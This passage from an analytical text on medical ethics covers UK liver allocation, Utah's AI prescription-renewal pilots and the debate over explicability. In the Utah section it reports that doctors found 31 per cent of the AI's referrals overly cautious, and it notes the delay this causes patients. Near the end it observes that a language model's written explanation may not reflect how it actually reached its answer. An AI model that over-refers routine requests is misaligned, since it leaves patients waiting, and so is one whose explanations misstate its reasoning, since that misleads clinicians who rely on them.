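NHS Blood and Transplant has altered the formula several times. In September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes. The change affected how many patients appeared in the rankings, and staff removed it after eight days. In May 2023, after discussions with the committee that monitors the scheme, the service set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer.

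A full review began after these changes. Patients could answer a survey from March 2025, and the service presented draft recommendations that September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, describes the main ones:

- The score should be based on need, and should include quality of life and more clinical factors.
- It should no longer use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients should have an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores.
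- A single system should cover the scored list and the variant list, with extra points for some diagnoses.

The draft would therefore move Britain closer to allocation by need and define need more broadly. PSC Support welcomed it but pointed out that good tools for measuring these patients' quality of life do not yet exist. The charity was also worried about delay, because the service had not made some agreed adjustments in more than five years. It wants centres to keep control of the livers they allocate themselves until a new scheme has been shown to work, because doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the formula ranks low.

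By the end of 2025 the committee had finished its work, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 criticism, and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase, putting the review into effect. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that the service's statisticians were also helping to evaluate the changes to make sure that no patients lose out. That is too much to promise, because with a fixed number of livers any change in the ranking moves somebody down. The statisticians can more realistically check that no group loses out without a good reason.

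On 2 December 2026 the service announced that, from the following week, children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors. Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, and doctors and families had campaigned for the change, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Lifetime fairness supports the new rule, but so does the simpler principle that children should not wait five times longer than adults.

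### What autonomy can mean when no patient can choose the rule

Neither Doreen nor Amir can choose the rule that ranks them, because each would be choosing for the other as well. Respect for autonomy can still require the health service to tell each patient their score, explain it and let them challenge it.

Knowing a score is useful because patients on the list have choices. If Amir learned that he was unlikely to get an offer for two years, he could ask whether a relative might donate part of a liver, agree to a riskier liver from the regional centre, or plan when to stop work. NHS Blood and Transplant told patients in *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018) that it could not predict their waiting times accurately. It cannot give an exact date, and a patient's score changes with each donor, but a calculator could still give him useful information by showing how he would have ranked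 for the last fifty livers.

It is harder to ensure that patients understand the score. The patient groups asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for a clear account of how much each factor counts. The official list of factors is not enough. In October 2025 it still included being an inpatient, with no note that this no longer affected the scores of patients without cancer. Most patients will not want the equations, but Amir should be able to learn that his age lowers his score, by roughly how much, and why.

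Doctors could use published weights to raise their own patients' scores. If being in hospital counted, for example, a doctor might admit someone who could have stayed at home. Relying on factors that are hard to manipulate, such as blood tests, is a better remedy than keeping the weights secret, because secrecy would also hide mistakes from the people most likely to notice them.

An existing national panel hears appeals about who may join the waiting list, but winning such an appeal does not raise a patient's priority. The review's proposal would let patients question their rank. This would help someone whose record contained a wrong test result, or whose condition was too rare for the formula to assess. It should not become a way for persistent or well-connected patients to get ahead, because every successful appeal moves someone else down, and that person will not know a hearing took place.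 The panel should therefore decide appeals on published grounds and consider how the same argument would affect other patients on the list. An objection to the rule itself, such as Amir's to the five-year limit, needs a public procedure in which patients like Doreen can respond.

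## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company founded in 2023 that also runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. A surgeon can still decline a liver allocated to a patient under the British formula, but Utah's pilot is meant to reach a stage where no doctor sees most renewals before the patient collects the medicine. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on the alternative, which may be a careful review by the patient's own doctor or no renewal at all.

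In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce justified the partnership on the grounds that renewals make up roughly 80 per cent of all medication activity and that delays cause people with chronic conditions to miss doses. It hoped that faster renewals would prevent hospital visits and save money.

### How a renewal works

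The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

1. The patient acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with generative AI, opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside company.
2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
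3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. The software asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

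The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they must see a clinician, in person or by video. Each renewal costs $4, according to Medical Economics (2026), and if the software does not clear a request, the patient gets a free video visit.

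The original list had 192 entries, including common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin and several statins, and the same memo gives kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins as examples of useful information in a full medical record.

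### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 and allowed it to temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In Doctronic's case, patients kept their right to sue, but the state's licensing division agreed not to treat the software's renewals as unlawful practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the software authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

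The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed physician's name is on every refill and that the licensing standards for these physicians "are untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, because the licensing division has promised not to discipline these physicians for renewals they have not seen. A physician in that position adds little accountability beyond the possibility of a lawsuit.

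The health law scholar Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI system is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. But in May 2026 the AI office found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals, and now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

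Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### From checking every case to checking a sample

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
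|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted on it |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The state later tightened the first step by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions of its own before moving to phase two. The AI office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, blood thinners could have moved to phase two after 250 patients, most of them taking blood pressure tablets, even if doctors had checked hardly any blood thinner renewals.

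The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the full review in the agreement. The twelve-month agreement expired in October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the office.

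### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a datasheet on the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. Doctors also reviewed the cases that the software had referred on clinical grounds, and judged 31 per cent of those referrals overly cautious.

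Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and a second doctor accepted about six of the other nine, which gives the 97 per cent figure. No second doctor reviewed the 91 that the first had accepted, so the second opinions could raise the figure but not lower it. If a second doctor had rejected five of those 91, both doctors would have supported the software in 86 cases.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case based on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the software and the doctor would both have missed it, and the case would have counted as agreement in the datasheet. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number.

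Doctors also disagree with one another, so 100 per cent agreement would be an unreasonable target. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Even so, Utah has set a stricter standard for another company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion must exceed 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 requests and 99 per cent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's original agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, and neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's thresholds.

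The state welcomed the software's overcaution. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the datasheet's statement that officials "aren't rushing" to reduce it. However, patients whom the software refers unnecessarily must wait for a doctor, and the wait matters most to those about to run out of tablets.

Like the sepsis alarm's accuracy, these figures do not measure benefit. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. To test for beneficence, the state would have to check whether people offered the service miss fewer doses and have fewer medical emergencies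 than similar people without it.

### What an absence of reported harm can show

According to the same update, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the risk in cases where its software and doctors disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is good news, but a small number of cases without harm is weak evidence of safety. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the rate of harm could still be when none has been observed.

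Suppose each renewal has a chance *p* of causing serious harm. The chance that *n* renewals in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, a value of *p* remains plausible if it gives this result at least a 5 per cent chance. The highest plausible value therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

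| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 83. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would seriously harm about 120 people. The true rate is probably much lower, because most of these drugs are fairly safe, but 250 renewals are too few to show that.

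The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every harm and that later renewals will resemble the earlier ones. Both assumptions are questionable. The state relied on reports from the company and the public, and a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may not connect this with a renewal. Doctors approved every renewal in phase one, so a clean record reflects the software and the doctors together. Spreading 250 patients over 192 drugs gives little more than one patient per drug, so the new requirement of 250 prescriptions for each group is an improvement.

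Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found some referrals too cautious. Cases handled by an earlier version are weaker evidence of the safety of a version that refers fewer patients. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing as much scrutiny as it did originally. One remedy would be to return a group of medicines to phase one whenever the company loosens the rules for referring patients.

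### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. It mainly argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose, checks for side effects and new interactions, and makes sure that the drug still works. Patients who skip this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

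The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and said that such letters should come out of public meetings. Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch. The state argued that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor still approved every renewal. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board ratified its letter unanimously on 21 May, including two members who had not signed it.

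The state's reply was a fair defence of phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to phases two and three. The state's only answer about those was that each phase must prove safe before the next begins. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said at the May meeting that an AI system's conclusions are only as good as its information, and that patients leave out parts of their history, sometimes by accident. The state's test could miss this problem, because more agreement between the software and doctors who read the same answers would not fill in the missing history.

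In response to the objection, the state set up a working group with the board, started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, and removed two drugs from the list. The drugs were flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache remedy. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the AI office proposed in a memo that every renewal be preceded by questions about bleeding, with a doctor's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. These checks are close to the reassessment the board had in mind.

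### Choosing what to compare it with

The board compared the software with a doctor who properly reassesses the patient. The AI office replied in its memo that many renewals don't involve such a reassessment.

| Without Doctronic, the patient might | What the person deciding would have |
|---|---|
| See her own doctor | Her full record and a chance to examine her |
| Have a covering doctor approve the request from a queue | Her record, but often only a brief look at it |
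| Ask a pharmacist for an emergency refill | Her dispensing history and a conversation in person |
| Use a telehealth service | Her own account, usually without earlier records |
| Go without | Nobody decides anything |

The office concluded that requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to a standard that several ordinary services do not meet. It admitted that this comparison is not a complete defence, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a pharmacist may know her. Drug Topics (2026) similarly points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's software cannot. A Utah pharmacist's emergency refill is also limited to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, whereas the software can authorise 90 days. The office also thinks a full record helps most with long-term illness, which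 is what the pilot covers.

The strongest case for the pilot is in the last row of the table. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The second figure overstates what faster renewals could achieve, because people also miss medication because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including being unable to afford it.

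Invented figures can illustrate how the software's effect depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose serious harm follows in 2 of every 1,000 cases when a doctor renews a prescription, 3 when the software does, and 10 when the prescription lapses. The software then causes one extra harm per 1,000 users if all of them would otherwise have seen a doctor, and prevents seven if all would have gone without. The number of harms is the same with or without the software if one user in eight would have gone without, because 125 lapsed prescriptions and 875 renewals by doctors also lead to 3 harms.

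The state therefore needs to know who uses the service, and the memo concedes that nobody has measured how users select themselves. Doctronic could ask patients what they would have done without it, but people are not very good at answering such questions. It would be better to offer the service to a random half of patients whose prescriptions are about to expire and compare how many in each half run out of medication.

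The right comparison may also differ between patients. Without the app, a man with no doctor and two days of statins left would realistically face a gap in treatment. A woman who has a good doctor but finds the app quicker would otherwise be reassessed by that doctor, so software that helps him could make her care slightly worse.

### Whether consent to an AI prescriber is informed

A patient who uses Doctronic knows that she is dealing with AI, unlike a woman whose clinic runs her mammogram through software. The required notice gives the company's name and contact details and explains how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the state. She must acknowledge the notice before going further, and she must also consent to taking part.

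She could know all of this and still misunderstand what she is agreeing to. The notice need not say whether a doctor will check the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the pilot moves to phase two, a doctor will no longer do so, and a patient returning for a second renewal might wrongly assume that one still did. The notice also need not mention that the software may lack her medical record. Her own doctor may not hear of the renewal either, because Doctronic sends the data to Surescripts but, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. A reasonable patient would want to know these things, and the notice could explain them in three sentences.

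The AI office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that it note why any decline. This respects autonomy better than a requirement, which would exclude people who have no previous provider or who want to keep a diagnosis private. But patients should know that declining leaves the software with less information about them, since otherwise they accept a risk without knowing about it.

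Some patients will consent because they have no good alternative. A woman whose tablets run out on Friday and whose next appointment is six weeks away is under pressure to consent, but Doctronic did not create that pressure, and removing the option would not make her freer. If the company also asked her to give up the right to sue, however, it would be exploiting her position. The clause denying liability for malpractice was therefore a problem of autonomy as well as a legal one.

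### Better access or a lower tier of care

According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Preliminary figures from OPLR, the state's Office of Professional Licensure Review, show that the number of primary care doctors per head fell by 14 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the number of specialists rose by 18 per cent. A $4 renewal, available at night and without a long drive, could help the people whom this shortage affects most. (Doctronic's ordinary video visits cost $39.)

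Critics think patients lose something when software does a doctor's work. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". If well-insured patients still get these from doctors while poorer and rural patients get a chatbot, Utah will have two tiers of care, though it already has a lower tier of people who get no renewal at all. Banning the software for everyone would make care more equal only by taking a useful service away from these people, so the levelling-down objection applies here too.

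The worry about tiers grows over time. If the state or insurers begin to treat the app as adequate primary care, they may put less effort into recruiting doctors to rural counties, and the stopgap will become permanent. The service also cannot replace a doctor for these patients, because it renews only what a clinician has already prescribed. It does nothing for someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure, or for someone who cannot get through an online identity check.

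The state could measure whether the pilot narrows inequality, and it has said that it will study effects on specific groups of patients. The most useful figures would be how many users live in shortage areas or have no regular doctor, how quickly patients the software refers reach a human, and how many users see a clinician within the year. If users without a regular doctor are no more likely to have one a year later, the app is replacing primary care instead of filling a gap.

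### The pilots added in October 2026

Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported a further expansion on 5 October. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women, though neither pilot had begun by 8 October. In the third, Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions, which goes further than Doctronic's pilot. It covers creams and other topical treatments for acne, but not severe acne or oral medicines.

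A doctor must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review the cases daily. After that, doctors will check a weekly sample. By the rule of three, if none of the first 100 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. That would be far too high for blood thinners, but it may be tolerable if the worst likely result is a rash. The AI office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is a sensible way to specify non-maleficence.

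With a first prescription, however, no doctor has already made the diagnosis. The drug may be mild, but the software could still mistake a more serious skin condition for acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its treatment recommendations. That figure would be more reassuring if it came from dermatologists who had examined the patients themselves. Sara Gerke, the Illinois law professor, asks whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review, which Utah has no power to decide.

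The AI office has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, and outside evaluators will now also vet each new one. The office's slides list several ways the state might regulate such systems permanently. One treats AI like a new doctor, with a supervised "digital residency" and a licence that the state can enforce. Another relies on structured clinical trials. A residency would show whether doctors approve of the software's decisions, which is roughly what phase one measures now. A trial with a comparison group could also show whether patients are better off with the software than with the care they would otherwise get.

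## The proposal to add explicability as a fifth principle

Explicability, the proposed fifth principle, concerns how an AI system works and who is responsible for it. Utah's prescription pilot leaves both partly unresolved. The state measured how often doctors agreed with Doctronic's software, but a patient cannot learn from that figure why the software passed her request to a doctor, and courts have not settled who is responsible for the software's mistakes. Supporters of a fifth principle think the usual four do not cover such gaps. Critics reply that explanations matter only because they help to keep patients safe, informed and fairly treated, which the four principles already require.

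### What Floridi and colleagues proposed

The philosopher Luciano Floridi led a group of experts who wanted to set out principles for AI in society generally, not only in medicine. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six existing statements on AI ethics, which contained 47 principles between them. Most fitted under the four principles of medical ethics. The rest asked in various words for transparency, intelligibility or accountability, and the group combined these demands into a fifth principle with two parts:

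- **Intelligibility** answers the question "how does it work?"
- **Accountability** answers the question "who is responsible for the way it works?"

A hospital can satisfy one part without the other. It might publish every weight in a formula but require nobody to answer complaints about it, or put a named manager in charge of a system no one can explain.

Floridi and colleagues argue that explicability makes the other four principles workable. People must understand what good or harm a system does before they can judge it by beneficence and non-maleficence. Autonomy requires them to know how it would act in their place before they decide which choices to hand over to it. Justice requires holding developers and users accountable for bad outcomes, which is possible only with some understanding of why they happened. They also recommend that people affected by important decisions be able to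 get a clear, factual explanation, and that governments consider an AI ombudsman and compulsory insurance for some products.

### The World Health Organization's six principles

In June 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced a longer list, with six principles for AI in health (WHO, 2021). *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (ITU, 2022), a reissue by the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the full guidance.

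| WHO principle | Nearest equivalent in Floridi's list |
|---|---|
| Protect autonomy | Respect for autonomy |
| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Beneficence and non-maleficence |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Explicability, first part |
| Foster responsibility and accountability | Explicability, second part |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Justice |
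| Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable | Beneficence, in part |

The longer list does not show that four principles are too few, because the guidance bases its six on the usual four and says that further moral requirements follow from these. The expert group behind the guidance included both sides of the debate. Effy Vayena, one of Floridi's co-authors, co-chaired it, and the philosopher Alex John London, a critic of compulsory explanations, was a member.

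The WHO's main improvement is to separate the two parts of explicability. It wants AI to be explainable "to the extent possible" and accepts that this may make it less accurate. But it says that institutions must take responsibility for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how an algorithm produced its result. The WHO also suggests holding everyone who developed or deployed a system responsible together, without proof of fault, so that they cannot blame one another.

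### The argument that four principles are enough

Frank Ursin and colleagues, who examined the views of professional bodies in radiology, argued that the four principles already require explanations. Autonomy requires them because a patient cannot give informed consent unless she understands how her doctors assessed her. Beneficence and non-maleficence require developers to build systems that people can oversee, because unnoticed errors hurt patients. Justice requires that patients be able to understand and appeal against decisions on equal terms. Other critics argue more generally that a moral principle states something worth pursuing for its own sake, whereas people want explanations as a means to something else.

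A much-discussed pneumonia case supports the critics, though it also shows how valuable an explanation can be. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In the records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. One model consisted of readable rules, and the researchers noticed that one rule treated asthma as a sign of low risk. They feared that a more accurate neural network had learned the same thing, along with other mistakes that nobody would spot, so they decided not to use the network.

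A test of accuracy might have missed the problem. To use invented figures, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 150 would die without it. A model that gives each of them a 5 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's old records. But if the hospital sends them all home because their risk is low, 100 more will die.

Because the rule was readable, people could see this danger before anyone was sent home, which a trial could not have made possible. That is a strong reason to want intelligible models, but it comes entirely from the principle of non-maleficence.

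### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London thinks that even the pneumonia case does not justify a general demand for explanations. In 2019 he argued that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care. He proposes defining what a system is for, testing it for that purpose against current practice, and forbidding other uses until they have been tested too.

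London points out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Experienced clinicians also make judgements they cannot fully explain. London argues that it is a "lethal prejudice" to always prefer a simple system when an opaque one finds more disease.

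The comparison with drugs is good but incomplete. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital and from year to year, whereas software changes with each version and the records it relies on differ between hospitals, as the varying thresholds for the sepsis alarm showed. Trial evidence therefore goes out of date faster for AI than for a drug. Knowing what a system relies on can help a hospital predict when it will fail, although repeated local testing would provide much of the same benefit.

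The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction makes sense, because a radiologist can look at the scan herself even if she can't follow the software, while nobody is there to notice an absurd result when a system acts alone.

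### Adams's defence of a fifth principle

In 2023 Jonathan Adams defended explicability against the charge that it adds nothing to the four principles. His argument has five steps.

1. The critics assume that a principle must be a moral norm of the most general kind. Beauchamp himself once described principles in this way.
2. But principlism originally placed its principles at a middle level, between moral theories and practical decisions. People who disagreed about theory could still accept them, and the principles earned their place by connecting theory with practice.
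3. A principle of this kind can be about other principles. In 2005 Joseph DeMarco proposed a "mutuality principle", which tells people to look for ways of advancing all the basic moral values together before they sacrifice one. He argued that it could not be derived from the other four.
4. Explicability works similarly, because it sets the conditions under which people can apply the four principles to AI. Any plausible moral theory will agree that professionals must understand their tools if they are to be responsible for the results, and that using a tool they know they cannot understand is reckless.
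5. Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too, so the principle might seem either to condemn much of ordinary medicine or to apply a double standard. Adams replies that a doctor's social environment, including the norms she absorbed in training, can explain her decisions even when she cannot. He thinks AI decisions lack a reliable link to such norms.

The first three steps show that explicability could count as a principle, but not that it demands anything new. Doctors must write legible prescriptions to help patients, avoid harming them, inform them and treat them equally, yet nobody proposes a principle of legibility. Even DeMarco's principle may not be independent of the others, because Beauchamp and Childress already allow people to infringe a norm only when no morally preferable alternative exists, which gives people a reason to look for one.

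Adams's case therefore depends on the fourth step, where "understand" could mean two things. It could mean knowing what a tool does, for whom it works and when it fails. A doctor would be reckless to use a tool without knowing this, but the four principles already require her to know it, since she can't weigh benefits against risks otherwise. If understanding a tool means knowing how it produces its results, the claim is false, because doctors don't fully know how lithium works and are not reckless to prescribe it.

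The people behind an AI system can explain more than the fifth step implies. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in the care-management score to its maker's decision, made for ordinary commercial reasons, to predict cost. They did not need to explain any individual patient's score. Adams could correctly reply that such a discovery does little to explain why a particular patient scored low, but a doctor's training also does little to explain a particular decision she made.

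### Whether any demand is left over

Tan and colleagues adopt explicability as a fifth principle for intensive care, arguing that clinicians cannot assess AI by the other four without it. To judge whether a recommendation will benefit a patient, for example, clinicians need to know whether the training data included enough similar patients. However, a manufacturer can publish who was in the data, and how well the system works for each group, without explaining any individual recommendation. Tan and colleagues also accept that patients may prefer a more accurate recommendation to one their doctors can explain.

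A better test is to imagine a system that satisfies the four principles and ask whether anyone still has a complaint. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to allocate places in a rehabilitation program. Trials show that it selects the patients who gain most. It works equally well for every group, and patients know the hospital uses it. Ian does not get a place and asks why. The hospital tells him that the model is right more often than any other method, but that nobody can say why it ranked him low.

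Ian could make at least three complaints. He cannot check whether the model used a wrong test result, which is a matter of justice. He cannot tell whether anything he does would improve his chances, which limits his ability to plan and so concerns his autonomy. Finally, he may think that people who make a serious decision about him owe him their reasons, even if hearing them would change nothing.

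The last complaint is the most likely to express a demand that the four principles miss. It fits the Belmont Report's "respect for persons" better than the narrower "respect for autonomy". But Ian would have the same complaint against a committee of doctors that turned him down without giving reasons. So if a principle is missing, it applies to all of medicine, and Adams explicitly wants to avoid extending explicability that far.

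The case for including accountability is different. The four principles cover what patients are owed but not who owes it. Specification fills that gap, but hospitals can skip it, as they did with the sepsis alarm. A separate heading for accountability may therefore be a useful reminder, even if it adds no new kind of duty.

### Interpretable models and explanations produced afterwards

How much a hospital can explain depends partly on the type of model. A person can follow every step of an interpretable model's calculation, such as adding up points for a short list of risk factors. A deep learning system passes data through many layers and adjusts a very large number of weights during training. Its designers know how they trained it, but usually cannot explain in ordinary terms why a particular scan received a high score.

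For such systems, researchers often use a second method to produce an explanation after the event. There are several kinds:

- **Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result.
- **Perturbation methods** change the input, for example by hiding part of a scan, and measure how the output changes.
- **Counterfactuals** show a small change to the input that would have reversed the result.

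An explanation of this kind simplifies the model, so it can leave out something important. One popular method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose an opaque model uses two facts about a patient to predict the risk of a fall.

| Patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither over 80 nor taking a sedative | 5% |
| Over 80 only | 10% |
| Taking a sedative only | 10% |
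| Both | 40% |

For a patient with both risk factors, the method must divide the extra 35 percentage points between them. If it adds age first, age contributes 5 points and the sedative contributes 30. If it adds the sedative first, the figures are reversed. The method averages the two orders and gives each factor 17.5 points.

The total is correct, but a nurse might conclude that without the sedative the model would predict a risk of 22.5 per cent, when it would predict 10 per cent. The explanation omits the most important fact about the model, which is that it treats the combination as far more dangerous than either factor alone. The explanation also does not show that stopping the sedative would prevent a fall, because the model has learned only which facts occur together in past records.

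Heat maps have a similar weakness. They show which area of an image mattered, but not which feature of that area. A bright patch on a chest X-ray might mean that the model detected a collapsed lung, or the tube doctors had already inserted to treat one. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is also model output and may not describe how the model reached that answer.

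### Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Even an imperfect explanation might help doctors decide when to trust a system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

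These figures probably overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of the studies counted as positive do not separate it from the benefit of the AI's answer. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's answer, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues also rated about 60 per cent of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because very few clinicians took part. In the only study that tested explanations during real-time care, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

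*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* made the right comparison, between AI with and without explanations. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent when they saw explanations, but while 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

Written explanations from language models had a larger effect in one experiment, though the cause is uncertain. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

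Some of this advantage may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group stayed ahead when the researchers adjusted for this difference. But they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, which left fewer cases to compare.

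Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step advice is compared with the third kind of advice, a list of five possible diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4 per cent of the time and the plain answer 30.6 per cent of the time. They followed the first diagnosis on the list 80 per cent of the time.

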